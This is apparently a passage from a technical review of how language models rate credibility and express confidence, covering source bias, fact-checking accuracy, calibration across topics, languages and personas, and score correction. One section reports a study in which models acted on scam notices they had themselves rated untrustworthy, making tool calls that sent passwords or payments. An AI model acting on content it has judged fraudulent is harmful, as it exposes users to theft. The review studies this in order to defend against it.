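*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that text-only models' source preferences vary with context, grow with model size, and differ more between news outlets than between academic venues or shopping sites. According to *Brand-as-Memory*, these preferences could persist even when a model is explicitly told to ignore the source. Anyone who wants to score an article and not its publisher should therefore remove the publisher's name, or at least score some articles with and without it.

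Hiding the name also makes it possible to rate a new site that has no reputation. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites. Llama 3.3 70B judged each article's accuracy with the help of web searches and checked it for bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, without seeing the site's name. Recent articles counted for more. If the newest article on a site is from year y and another is from year x, the older one has a weight of

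1 / (y − x + 1)

so an article from two years earlier counts for a third as much. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no rules fitted to examples, then turned the weighted results into a rating for the site.

With these weights, the system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's five-level rating of factual accuracy for 95% of sites, compared with 90% when all articles counted equally. A method that relied more on what the model already knew about each site reached 85%, and most of its errors were on 30 new sites. The decision tree learned from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so the result shows that article text can be used to reproduce one organisation's judgements, but it doesn't show that those judgements are right. The system also takes far more work than asking a model for a score.

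### True and false claims

Early scores for claims were far too high. In *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2023), the OpenAI model text-davinci-003 scored 22,337 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact for truthfulness, from 0 to 100. It gave 11,887 of them a score of 80 or more, but journalists had labelled 5,018 of those (42%) false. The false statements include some that PolitiFact rated "Barely True", but 80 is a high score for those even if it expresses how much of a statement is true rather than the chance that it is true.

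The high scores still contained some information, since the journalists had labelled 69% of all the statements false. The exact counts may be wrong, because the published totals imply that only 147 statements labelled true scored below 80, which seems too few. Li and colleagues also conclude that the model was more objective than the journalists and could help correct their biases. They cite its use of fewer subjective words and its frequent disagreement with the journalists, but neither shows that the model was right.

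The wording of a claim can change a model's verdict on it. *On Fact and Frequency* (van de Sande, Acar and colleagues, 2025) took false statements about the climate that three models had correctly called false and reworded them with expressions of uncertainty. The models no longer called about 25% of the reworded statements false, and this share rose to about half with phrases such as "it is believed that". Some of these changes are correct, because "some people believe the Earth is flat" is a true statement about people. A prompt should therefore make clear whether the model should judge the underlying claim or the sentence as written.

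More recent ratings separate true from false better. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false and 466 credible news items, all published since September 2024. Three fairly small models rated them for credibility from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings by topic and the gap between credible news and false claims.

| Model and items rated | Finance | Health | Education | Elections | Public services | All topics |
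|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, false claims | 3.39 | 3.75 | 3.56 | 3.34 | 3.91 | 3.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, credible news | 5.57 | 5.91 | 5.60 | 5.64 | 5.82 | 5.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gap | 2.18 | 2.15 | 2.04 | 2.30 | 1.91 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 2 27B, false claims | 2.50 | 2.84 | 2.62 | 2.52 | 2.96 | 2.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, credible news | 4.44 | 5.08 | 4.52 | 4.45 | 5.14 | 4.76 |
| Gemma 2 27B, gap | 1.94 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.94 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
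| GPT-4o mini, false claims | 2.73 | 2.83 | 2.50 | 2.72 | 3.44 | 2.77 |
| GPT-4o mini, credible news | 4.98 | 5.35 | 5.03 | 5.14 | 5.36 | 5.20 |
| GPT-4o mini, gap | 2.24 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.42 | 1.92 | 2.43 |

Every model rated credible news about two points higher than false claims in every topic. The differences between topics were much smaller and inconsistent across models. Public services had the smallest gap for Llama and GPT-4o mini, but the second largest for Gemma. As in any comparison between groups, a difference between topics can also come from the items in each group rather than the model.

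The models also differed in strictness. False claims received an average rating below 3 from Gemma and GPT-4o mini, but 3.56 from Llama. A rule that flags everything rated 3 or lower would therefore flag the average false claim with the first two models but not with Llama.

The false claims and the news items came from different kinds of sources, so the models might have told them apart by format. Kanaan and colleagues tested this by removing quotations, attributions and the names of US politicians from the false claims. The gaps hardly changed on the 278 items in this test. The models therefore probably didn't rely on the simplest cues, but they could still have relied on subtler differences in style.

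### A smaller gap on newly generated text

The gap almost disappeared on model-written text. Kanaan and colleagues had four models write misleading stories about recent events and used GPT-4o mini to select those that seemed credible and worth sharing. Three models then rated 250 of these stories and 250 pieces of genuine information on the same topics. The genuine information scored only 0.38 points higher with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.61 with Gemma 2 27B and 0.62 with GPT-OSS 20B.

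Two people checked 150 of the selected stories and classed 114 as true, 28 as impossible to verify and eight as misleading. None was verifiably false, and the 95% interval for the share of false stories runs from 0% to 2.5%. The models that were supposed to write misinformation had mostly written accurate text, and selecting stories for apparent credibility may have made this more likely. Even a perfect judge of truth would have given most of these stories high ratings, so the small gap does not show that models fail to recognise falsehoods written by other models.

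The two checkers often disagreed about whether a story was true or impossible to verify, so the figure of 114 is uncertain. But they agreed completely about which stories were problematic, which matters more here. Any study that uses generated "misinformation" needs a check like this before counting a high credibility score as an error.

### Acting on notices rated untrustworthy

A low credibility score is of little use if the model then acts as if the text were true. To test whether this happens, Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 false notices, each with a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords, personal details or payments, much like ordinary scams. The other 117 gave false information about schedules, places or procedures.

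Five models each rated a notice from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, a user then asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars. The researchers counted a harmful action when the model made a complete tool call with the harmful content. They also ran the test without the rating step.

| Model | Acted on false notices, no rating step | Acted on false notices, after rating | Acted on false notices it had rated 3 or lower | Acted on genuine notices, after rating |
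|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

The models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. These rates are at most 12 percentage points lower than the rates for all false notices, so a low rating did little to prevent action. However, in four of the five models, each extra point of credibility multiplied the odds of acting by between 2.3 and 16.9.

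The kind of action mattered more. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every request for passwords or payments, but it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, even though it gave those an average credibility of only 1.70. Acting on such a notice at a user's request can be reasonable, since a wrong calendar entry does less damage than a stolen password and the model couldn't check whether a meeting had moved. The study didn't record whether the model warned the user as it acted.

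The harmful actions were due in large part to the user's request. When users simply forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their former level. For notices rated 3 or lower, the rate of harmful actions fell from 67% to 27%. But correct actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion, so the models were acting less often overall, not more selectively. Adding typical signs of a scam to the notices lowered their average credibility rating by 0.96 points but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

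Leaving out the rating step raised harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. The increase was 27 points for requests for passwords and payments, and 7 points for the other notices. Asking for a credibility score thus changes the behaviour the score is supposed to predict. A test that always asks for a rating first will make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use, where nobody asks for one. Having a model rate a message before acting on it may be an easy precaution, though it made no difference for Qwen3-14B.

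A general warning about misinformation also reduced harmful actions, by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but correct actions on genuine notices fell from 89% to 48%.

Training had a larger effect. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, then tested them on 204 real scams and false claims. When the models rated each message first, harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 87% to 16% for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's correct actions on genuine requests also fell, from 98% to 84%. Without the rating step, the trained Llama model still acted on 71% of the harmful messages and the trained Gemma model on 44%.

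## Comparing scores between content types, languages and groups of people

A model may give health claims higher credibility scores than political ones, or state more confidence when answering in English than in Swahili. Mean scores alone can't show whether the scores are biased or the claims and answers in one group are right more often.

### What a difference in mean score means

Overconfidence is mean score minus accuracy, so a mean score is accuracy plus overconfidence. Subtracting one group's figures from another's gives

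difference in mean score = difference in accuracy + difference in overconfidence

When a model scores other people's claims, "accuracy" in this formula is the share of the claims that are true.

Suppose a model's scores for health claims average 0.85 and 85% of those claims are true, while its scores for political claims average 0.75 and only 60% of those are true. Accurate scores would differ by 0.25 on average, the same as the difference in the share of true claims. The model's scores differ by only 0.10 because its scores for political claims average 0.15 too high. Someone who saw only the mean scores might wrongly conclude that the scores for political claims were too low.

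Good overall calibration can also hide errors within groups. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two subjects and always states 80% confidence. If it gets 90 right in one and 70 in the other, its overall accuracy is 80% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But the ECE within each subject is 0.10, because the model is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second. If the bins are the same, combining groups can cancel errors but never add to them, so the overall ECE is at most the weighted average of the groups' ECEs.

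Chance inflates ECE more in small groups. Overconfidence has no such bias, and its margin of error is easy to estimate. For two groups of n answers each, the 95% margin on the difference in overconfidence is about

1.96 × √(2v/n)

where v is the variance of score minus outcome, roughly 0.2 when accuracy is near 70%. With 145 answers per group the margin is about 10 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 5 takes about 600 answers per group.

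A model tends to be more overconfident on whichever group is harder for it, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Even a clear difference in overconfidence between groups may therefore have little to do with the content. The most informative comparisons are between groups on which the model has similar accuracy.

### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Scores can't be calibrated in every group and also produce the same rate of mistakes in every group when the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of true claims, and the scores don't separate true from false perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) proved this.

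In the next example, a model gives each of 100 health claims and 100 political claims one of two scores. A website accepts every claim that scores above 50%.

| | Health | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored 80% | 75, of which 60 true | 25, of which 20 true |
| Claims scored 20% | 25, of which 5 true | 75, of which 15 true |
| False claims accepted | 15 of 35 (43%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| True claims rejected | 5 of 65 (8%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |

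The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet the website rejects 43% of true political claims and only 8% of true health claims. It also accepts a much larger share of false health claims than of false political claims.

A short calculation shows why no cleverer set of scores would avoid the problem. Let p be the share of a group's claims that are true, a the mean score of the true claims and b the mean score of the false ones. Calibration requires the group's mean score to equal p:

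p·a + (1 − p)·b = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a)

Two groups with the same a and the same b must also have the same p, unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues' result concerns these mean scores, while Chouldechova's concerns thresholds. She showed that if p differs between the groups and accepted claims are equally likely to be true in both, the two error rates can't both be equal across the groups.

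Whether calibration or equal error rates matter more depends on how the scores are used. A reader who treats a score of 80% as a probability needs the scores to be calibrated within each group. A platform that hides low-scoring posts may care more about hiding the same share of true posts from each group. Unequal error rates don't prove that the scores are miscalibrated, and even with calibrated scores, most of the harm from mistakes can fall on one group.

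### Nineteen chat models on 15 kinds of label

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki tested how much calibration varies with content. They had 19 chat models label up to 500 texts for each of 15 tasks and state a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. They compared the models' labels with those in existing research datasets. The median ECE over the 15 tasks ranged from 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.333 for GPT-5.6 Luna. It was 0.167 for Haiku 4.5, 0.189 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 0.233 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

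Each model's results varied at least as much between tasks. The table shows accuracy followed by ECE for six of them.

| Task | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of a news article | 79%, 0.032 | 80%, 0.115 | 77%, 0.157 |
| Politeness | 65%, 0.046 | 68%, 0.233 | 60%, 0.335 |
| Political leaning of a short statement | 60%, 0.135 | 64%, 0.249 | 65%, 0.235 |
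| Emotion | 62%, 0.137 | 50%, 0.363 | 54%, 0.279 |
| Features of Indian English | 45%, 0.272 | 45%, 0.291 | 43%, 0.435 |
| Empathy in peer support | 39%, 0.514 | 39%, 0.582 | 37%, 0.618 |

All 19 chat models failed on empathy, with ECEs from 0.480 to 0.639. They chose the right label out of three 34% to 39% of the time, hardly better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was probably at least as confident on empathy as on tasks it did well. A model's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. On that assumption, Sol's mean confidence was 99% on empathy and 92% on the political leaning of articles.

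Difficulty explains only part of the pattern. ECE mostly rises as accuracy falls, but Opus 5 was even less accurate at matching film characters to one of 114 stock types (32%) than at labelling empathy, and its ECE on film characters was much lower, at 0.367.

Bad labels probably don't explain the empathy result. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, had scored a macro-F1 of 71.6 on this task after training on labelled examples, while no chat model scored above 31.4. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and counts every label equally. The labels must therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn. The chat models seem to have used a different definition of empathy, and their confidence may have reflected that definition rather than the one behind the labels.

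A model's median expected calibration error (ECE) across tasks is a poor predictor of its error on any one task. Luna had the worst median but an ECE of 0.086 when labelling headlines as misinformation, while Opus 5 had the best median but was still poorly calibrated on empathy. Ibrahim and Zaki sensibly recommend checking a model's confidence scores on a small labelled sample for each concept before using them.

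Some of the differences between models come from how they write their scores. Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 use a few round numbers for many of their scores. Switching to bins with equal numbers of items raised the median ECE from 0.066 to 0.089 for Opus 5, from 0.073 to 0.123 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.075 to 0.156 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 still had the lowest median of the chat models.

Missing scores make comparisons between tasks harder. DeepSeek V3.2 often wrote a negative number to indicate that it was giving no confidence estimate. It did this for 183 texts in the emotion task and 341 in the misinformation task, so its two ECEs cover very different shares of the texts. Unusable labels were concentrated in implicit hate speech, which the researchers used only as a pilot task. The software could not use 368 of Mistral Medium's replies on that task or 266 of Haiku 4.5's, compared with only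 nine of Sol's.

### A decision model's scores

Ibrahim and Zaki mainly studied Jev, a commercial *decision model* that chooses from a list of labels and returns a probability for each one along with a confidence score, without writing any text. Its scores are therefore not stated confidence, so its results should be considered separately from those of the 19 chat models.

Jev's median ECE was 0.157, but it was also poorly calibrated on empathy, with an ECE of 0.538. It gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the texts in that task. Its labels for those texts were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 37.1% for all its empathy labels, so high confidence barely helped a user identify correct labels.

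The researchers had predicted in their registered plan that Jev would be worse calibrated on Indian English than on most similar tasks, but it was better calibrated. Its ECE was 0.063, less than half its median on the other tasks with short texts, while the chat models' ECEs on Indian English ranged from 0.265 to 0.712. Accuracy accounts for some of Jev's advantage over the chat models, because Jev got 71% of the labels right and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 46%. The task was to identify grammatical features of Indian English, so it doesn't show whether a model would rate statements by speakers of Indian English fairly.

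### The same questions in different languages

Languages are easier to compare than topics, because researchers can translate the same questions. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared languages using MMMLU, a human-translated version of MMLU. It tested models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The score was token confidence, here the probability of the chosen option's letter, so the results may not hold for stated confidence.

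| Model | ECE, English | ECE, 14 other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
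| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Token confidence separated right from wrong answers better in English for all eight models, and expected calibration error (ECE) was lower in English for all except Olmo3. Training on more languages may narrow the gap. The difference in ECE was 0.016 for Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, and 0.055 for Qwen2.5, which covers 29. Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text, so the number of languages may not fully explain the smaller difference.

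The direction of the error differed between models. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English but underconfident in other languages, even though its accuracy fell from 61% to 41%. That is the reverse of the hard-easy effect. One possible cause is how the researchers measured confidence. They used the probability of the answer letter out of the model's whole vocabulary, so the score falls whenever the model assigns some probability to starting its reply with something other than a letter.

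ECE alone is misleading for some languages. LLaMA3's lowest ECE outside English was in Yoruba, at 0.082, which means its scores were fairly close to its accuracy. But it got only 27% of the Yoruba questions right, when guessing among four options would get 25%, and its AUROC was 0.58, so neither its answers nor its scores were much use to a Yoruba speaker.

LLaMA3's Chinese results also don't fit together. Accuracy was 23.1% and AUROC was 0.506, so the scores carried almost no information. With an ECE of 0.419, the Brier score should then be at least about

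0.231 × 0.769 + 0.419² = 0.35

but the study gives 0.196. The ECE and the Brier score may come from different versions of the confidence score. This casts some doubt on LLaMA3's fivefold gap in ECE between English and other languages, though not on the general pattern across the eight families.

Zhou and colleagues also tested LLaMA3 on a reading test in 122 languages. The model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better in languages with more web text (rank correlation 0.66). To find out where calibration gets worse, they calculated the probability of the final answer at each of the model's layers. Calibration in English was best at the last layer, but in most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about the 24th of LLaMA3's 32 layers, and then declined. They suggest that training dominated by English adapts the last layers to English output. Anyone who can run the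 model could calculate confidence at an earlier layer, but users of a closed service can't.

### Instruction tuning and languages outside the training data

Training a model to follow instructions can raise its confidence in languages that the training barely covers. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on instruction datasets in widely used languages and tested them on the same questions in 42 languages. They too measured token confidence. These are the average results before and after training on OpenHermes, one of the datasets.

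| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 0.051 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 0.041 | 0.053 |

In Yoruba, which the training data did not include, confidence rose and accuracy stayed the same, so the whole increase was overconfidence. But the harm varied greatly between models, and on a second test with 29 languages, Mistral's expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly, from 0.150 to 0.132.

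A small change to the training, called *label smoothing*, removed most of the calibration error. Ordinary training pushes the probability of each correct token towards 100%. With label smoothing, the target is about 90%, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over all tokens. Gemma's ECE was 0.044 with label smoothing and 0.317 without it, while its accuracy was nearly the same (37.0% and 37.2%). The change required no extra examples in the less common languages.

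### Fact-checking in 30 languages

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) asked five models to classify 61,514 professionally fact-checked claims in 30 languages. They measured accuracy but not confidence. Accuracy differed considerably between languages and topics. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B declined only 10% and had an accuracy of 63%. Part of GPT-4o's lead may come from the claims it skipped.

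All the models made more mistakes on claims stated as facts than on claims stated as opinions. A model equally confident about both would therefore be more overconfident about the factual claims, which matter most to a fact-checker.

The questions in MMMLU are translations of each other, but each language's fact-checkers chose these claims separately. A difference between Tamil and German may therefore come from the choice of claims rather than the language. An audit of credibility scores by language should either translate the same claims or compare claims on similar topics.

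### Medical specialties

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven clinical specialties. They measured stated confidence by having each model answer, then reread the question with its answer and rate its certainty. Overall, this worked less well than *semantic entropy*, a measure of disagreement among ten replies to the same question. If pⱼ is the share of replies that choose option j,

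semantic entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The entropy is 0 if all ten replies agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two options. The researchers used entropy in their main comparison of specialties, so the differences they found there are in how much the replies agreed, not in stated confidence.

The most accurate model for a specialty or type of question was not always the best calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B got 89% right and Llama-3.1-70B 85%, but Llama had the better Brier score. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the small Llama-3.2-3B got 51% right, yet its uncertainty best separated right answers from wrong ones. On questions about procedures, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on medical text had the highest accuracy and the worst calibration.

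Any single difference here is weak evidence, because each of the six common specialties had only 145 questions and comparing many models across many specialties will produce some differences by chance. In paediatrics, the p-value for the difference in Brier score was 0.05 even before correcting for the other comparisons.

The results for speech and language pathology need even more caution. All ten models scored between 27% and 35% on its four-option questions, although DeepSeek-R1-70B got 93% right in clinical psychology. Large and small models are unlikely to all do this badly on ordinary exam questions. A faulty answer key would produce this pattern, so it is worth checking the key before attributing unusually high overconfidence in one group to the model.

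Confidence scores may be useless on the hardest medical questions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested two small models for medical images on MedXpertQA, a test of specialist-level reasoning. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, and none of the methods tried for improving the scores changed this. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that five confidence signals also performed near chance on this test. It suggests that confidence reflects familiarity with general medicine, which has little to do with the expert reasoning these questions require.

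When scores don't track accuracy, a stricter threshold can't help, because the answers above it would on average be no more accurate than those below. A hospital that tested a model only on routine questions could therefore trust its high scores on non-routine cases, where they are least related to accuracy.

### Confidence when a model plays a person

A model's stated confidence can change with the kind of person it is told to be. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer questions as an expert or a layperson, or as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' stated confidence varied in line with stereotypes about these people, while their accuracy stayed the same.

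Accuracy did not change, so the difference in confidence was entirely a difference in overconfidence. This also matters for ordinary software, because developers often begin a prompt with an instruction such as "You are an experienced physician". If the instruction raises stated confidence without improving the answers, a confidence threshold that the developers chose without it will let through more mistakes.

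The researchers also proposed Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, a method for reducing overconfidence. One prompt shows the model the question and asks only for a confidence score, then a separate prompt asks for the answer. On MMLU and the harder science test GPQA, this significantly reduced overconfidence and made the scores respond more to the difficulty of the questions.

Like any confidence given before the answer, these scores can help someone decide which questions to send to an expert, but not which of two answers to choose. Overconfidence can fall on average without closing the gap between personas, so an audit should run both prompts with each persona and compare the gaps.

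When researchers use models with personas to simulate survey respondents, the models may exaggerate real differences. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models the personal details and attitudes of people from an earlier experiment. They had rated their confidence in one of their own beliefs from 1 to 7, then predicted how confident they would be if a trusted expert called the explanation "a mystery". They expected to lose 0.61 points of confidence in religious beliefs and 1.13 in scientific ones. Answering as these people, the models lost 1.01 to 1.58 points on scientific beliefs, but their confidence in religious ones changed only by between −0.25 and +0.09. Someone relying on the simulated answers would wrongly conclude that people expect such a reply to have almost no effect on their confidence in religious beliefs.

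### The speaker behind a statement

A researcher can test whether a model favours certain speakers by attributing the same statement to different people. The words don't change, so any difference in the average score comes from the speaker. Guan did this with obscure, meaningless statements in New Age language, attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. In the original experiment, people from 24 countries rated the credibility of such statements from 1 to 7. Among the people in Guan's sample, the average rating was 4.34 for the scientist and 3.69 for the spiritual leader. Guan then wrote similar, equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. The table shows the scientist's rating minus the spiritual leader's when the models answered as themselves.

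| Model | New Age wording | Physics wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.02 | +0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | −0.92 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.09 | +1.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −4.60 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.92 | −0.46 |

With the New Age wording, all six models rated the spiritual leader higher, the opposite of what people did. With the physics wording, four of them rated the scientist higher. The models seem to have rated how well the speaker fitted the topic. There were only two statements of each kind, so the effect sizes could be quite different with other statements.

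Guan's experiment shows that the speaker's identity changes the score, but it could not test whether the change makes the score more or less accurate, because the statements were neither true nor false. Sometimes a speaker's record is a good reason to trust a claim more. In another of Guan's experiments, one villager had correctly forecast the level of a river in 18 weeks out of 20 and another in 10 out of 20. If both outcomes are equally likely in advance and the records are a fair guide, a new forecast has a 90% chance of being right from the first villager and a 50% chance from the second, a gap of 40 points. The gap between the models' ratings of the two villagers' new forecasts ranged from 15.5 points (Llama) to 41.1 points (Qwen), and most models gave the record less weight than this calculation does.

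The models also gave less weight to the same record when the explanation for it was spiritual. In one version the better forecaster read a marked post in the water, and in another the forecaster received messages from a river spirit. The spiritual explanation reduced the advantage of the better record by about 5 to 18 points when the villagers gave natural causes for other events, such as a fever. Part of this reduction may be reasonable, because nobody can check the spiritual method. For Haiku and Qwen, the advantage shrank at least as much when the forecaster relied on intuition.

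Dialect might affect credibility scores in a similar way. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models linked writers of standard German with words such as "organized" and "methodical", and dialect writers with "spontaneous" and "creative". When Llama 3.1 8B generated characters based on the texts, it gave women's names to about 46% of the standard German writers and only 16% of the dialect writers. These results concern personality and gender rather than credibility, but a model that links dialect with being less methodical might also give dialect writers lower credibility scores.

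A direct test would take claims known to be true or false and present each one in both dialects, or with speakers who differ only in gender or nationality. Accuracy is then the same for both groups by design, so any difference in mean score is a difference in overconfidence. Such a test also needs far fewer claims, because each claim is equally true or false in both versions and its outcome cancels out of the comparison. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, 100 claims are enough to measure the average difference to within about 0.02. Comparing the AUROC for each group is also useful, because a model could give both groups the same average score but be worse at telling true claims from false ones in one of them.

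## Correcting scores with labelled examples

Retraining a model takes access to its weights. Anyone with a set of labelled examples can instead leave the model alone and correct its scores afterwards, which researchers call *recalibration*. It has three steps:

1. Collect the model's scores for items with known answers, and mark each item right or wrong.
2. Use some of these items to fit a *map*, a rule that turns each raw score into a corrected one.
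3. Apply the map to the other items, and check whether the corrected scores match the share that is right.

The third step is needed because a map can fit chance patterns in the examples used to build it. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, corrected the scores of Laya, a small decision model that, like Jev, returns a probability for each option. One type of map cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) over four groups of questions from 0.143 to exactly 0 on the items used to fit it. On other items, the average ECE was 0.108.

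When labels are scarce, the same items can be used for both fitting and testing. Khan and Misri divided their items into five parts, fitted the correction map on four, applied it to the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been held out once. Every item's score was therefore corrected by a map fitted without that item's label.

These steps also work for claims that fact-checkers have labelled true or false. For news outlets, though, a map can only convert a model's scores into one organisation's ratings.

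### Binning, logistic scaling and isotonic regression

*Binning* replaces each score with the share of labelled answers in its bin that were right. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 95% becomes 80%, 80% becomes 70% and 50% becomes 60%. ECE on those same answers falls to 0, because each score now equals the accuracy of its bin. The new scores would fit new answers less well, especially at the lowest level, where the 60% comes from only ten answers.

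*Logistic scaling*, usually called Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve. If c is the raw score,

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b)))

The term ln(c / (1 − c)) is the log-odds of the raw score c. The number a stretches or compresses the log-odds, and b shifts them. Software finds the pair that makes the observed labels most probable. In the example, a = 1/3 and b = 0.4 turn 95%, 80% and 50% into 79.9%, 70.3% and 59.9%, almost the same values as binning gives. The formula also corrects scores that never occurred in the examples. For instance, a raw 90% becomes 76%.

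A score of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so software has to move it slightly towards 50% before using it. The size of this adjustment matters for chat models that often write "100". With the same a and b, treating 100% as 99.99% gives a corrected score of 97%, while treating it as 99% gives 87%. It is best to choose the size of the adjustment before fitting a and b.

*Temperature scaling* is the special case in which b = 0. It can't move a score from above 50% to below it, so it can't fully correct a model that is confident and mostly wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested the stated confidence of 11 small models on two multiple-choice tests, with 200 labelled questions per test for fitting. If all raw scores are above 50% and accuracy is below 50%, ECE must stay above 0.5 minus accuracy at any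 temperature. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% right on TruthfulQA, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283, while logistic scaling gave 0.060.

*Isotonic regression* finds the best-fitting map that never decreases. It starts from the accuracy at each distinct score and merges neighbouring levels wherever a higher score has lower accuracy. Suppose eight of the ten answers at 50% had been right instead of six. Their accuracy would be 80%, higher than the 70% accuracy of answers scored 80%. Binning would then reverse the order of the two levels, while isotonic regression would give both 29/40 = 72.5%.

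### Calibration improves but ranking stays the same

If a correction always maps a higher raw score to a higher corrected score, the answers stay in the same order. Any threshold on the corrected scores then accepts the same answers as some threshold on the raw scores, so AUROC in the 100-answer example is 0.588 both before and after correction. Merging the 80% and 50% levels would lower it to 0.580, because answers at those two levels would become tied.

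In Shen's tests, isotonic regression merged an average of 20.2 distinct scores into 5.3, and sometimes into one. Logistic scaling kept all the scores distinct, because the fitted *a* was positive in all 22 combinations of model and test. If *a* were negative, the map would reverse the ranking. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) got *a* = −0.30 for one model on an easy set of maths problems, where it answered 94% correctly. It is therefore worth checking the sign of *a* before using a map.

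Corrected scores can therefore be well calibrated and still give almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of the questions right on Shen's science test. Logistic scaling cut its ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, but its AUROC was 0.516, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Which map to use

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares four ways of correcting stated confidence, each fitted on half of the labelled answers and tested on the other half. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on the test half.

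| Questions and model | Raw | Logistic | Binning | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.302 |
| NQOpen, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.304 |
| NQOpen, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.191 | 0.057 | 0.245 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.232 | 0.078 | 0.021 |

Logistic scaling was best or nearly best each time, and binning made the scores on MMLU worse. Logistic scaling also needs fewer labels. Khan and Misri needed roughly 20 labelled items per group to cut the average error by about a third with logistic scaling, compared with 40 for binning and 80 for isotonic regression. Their texts and labels came from language models, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

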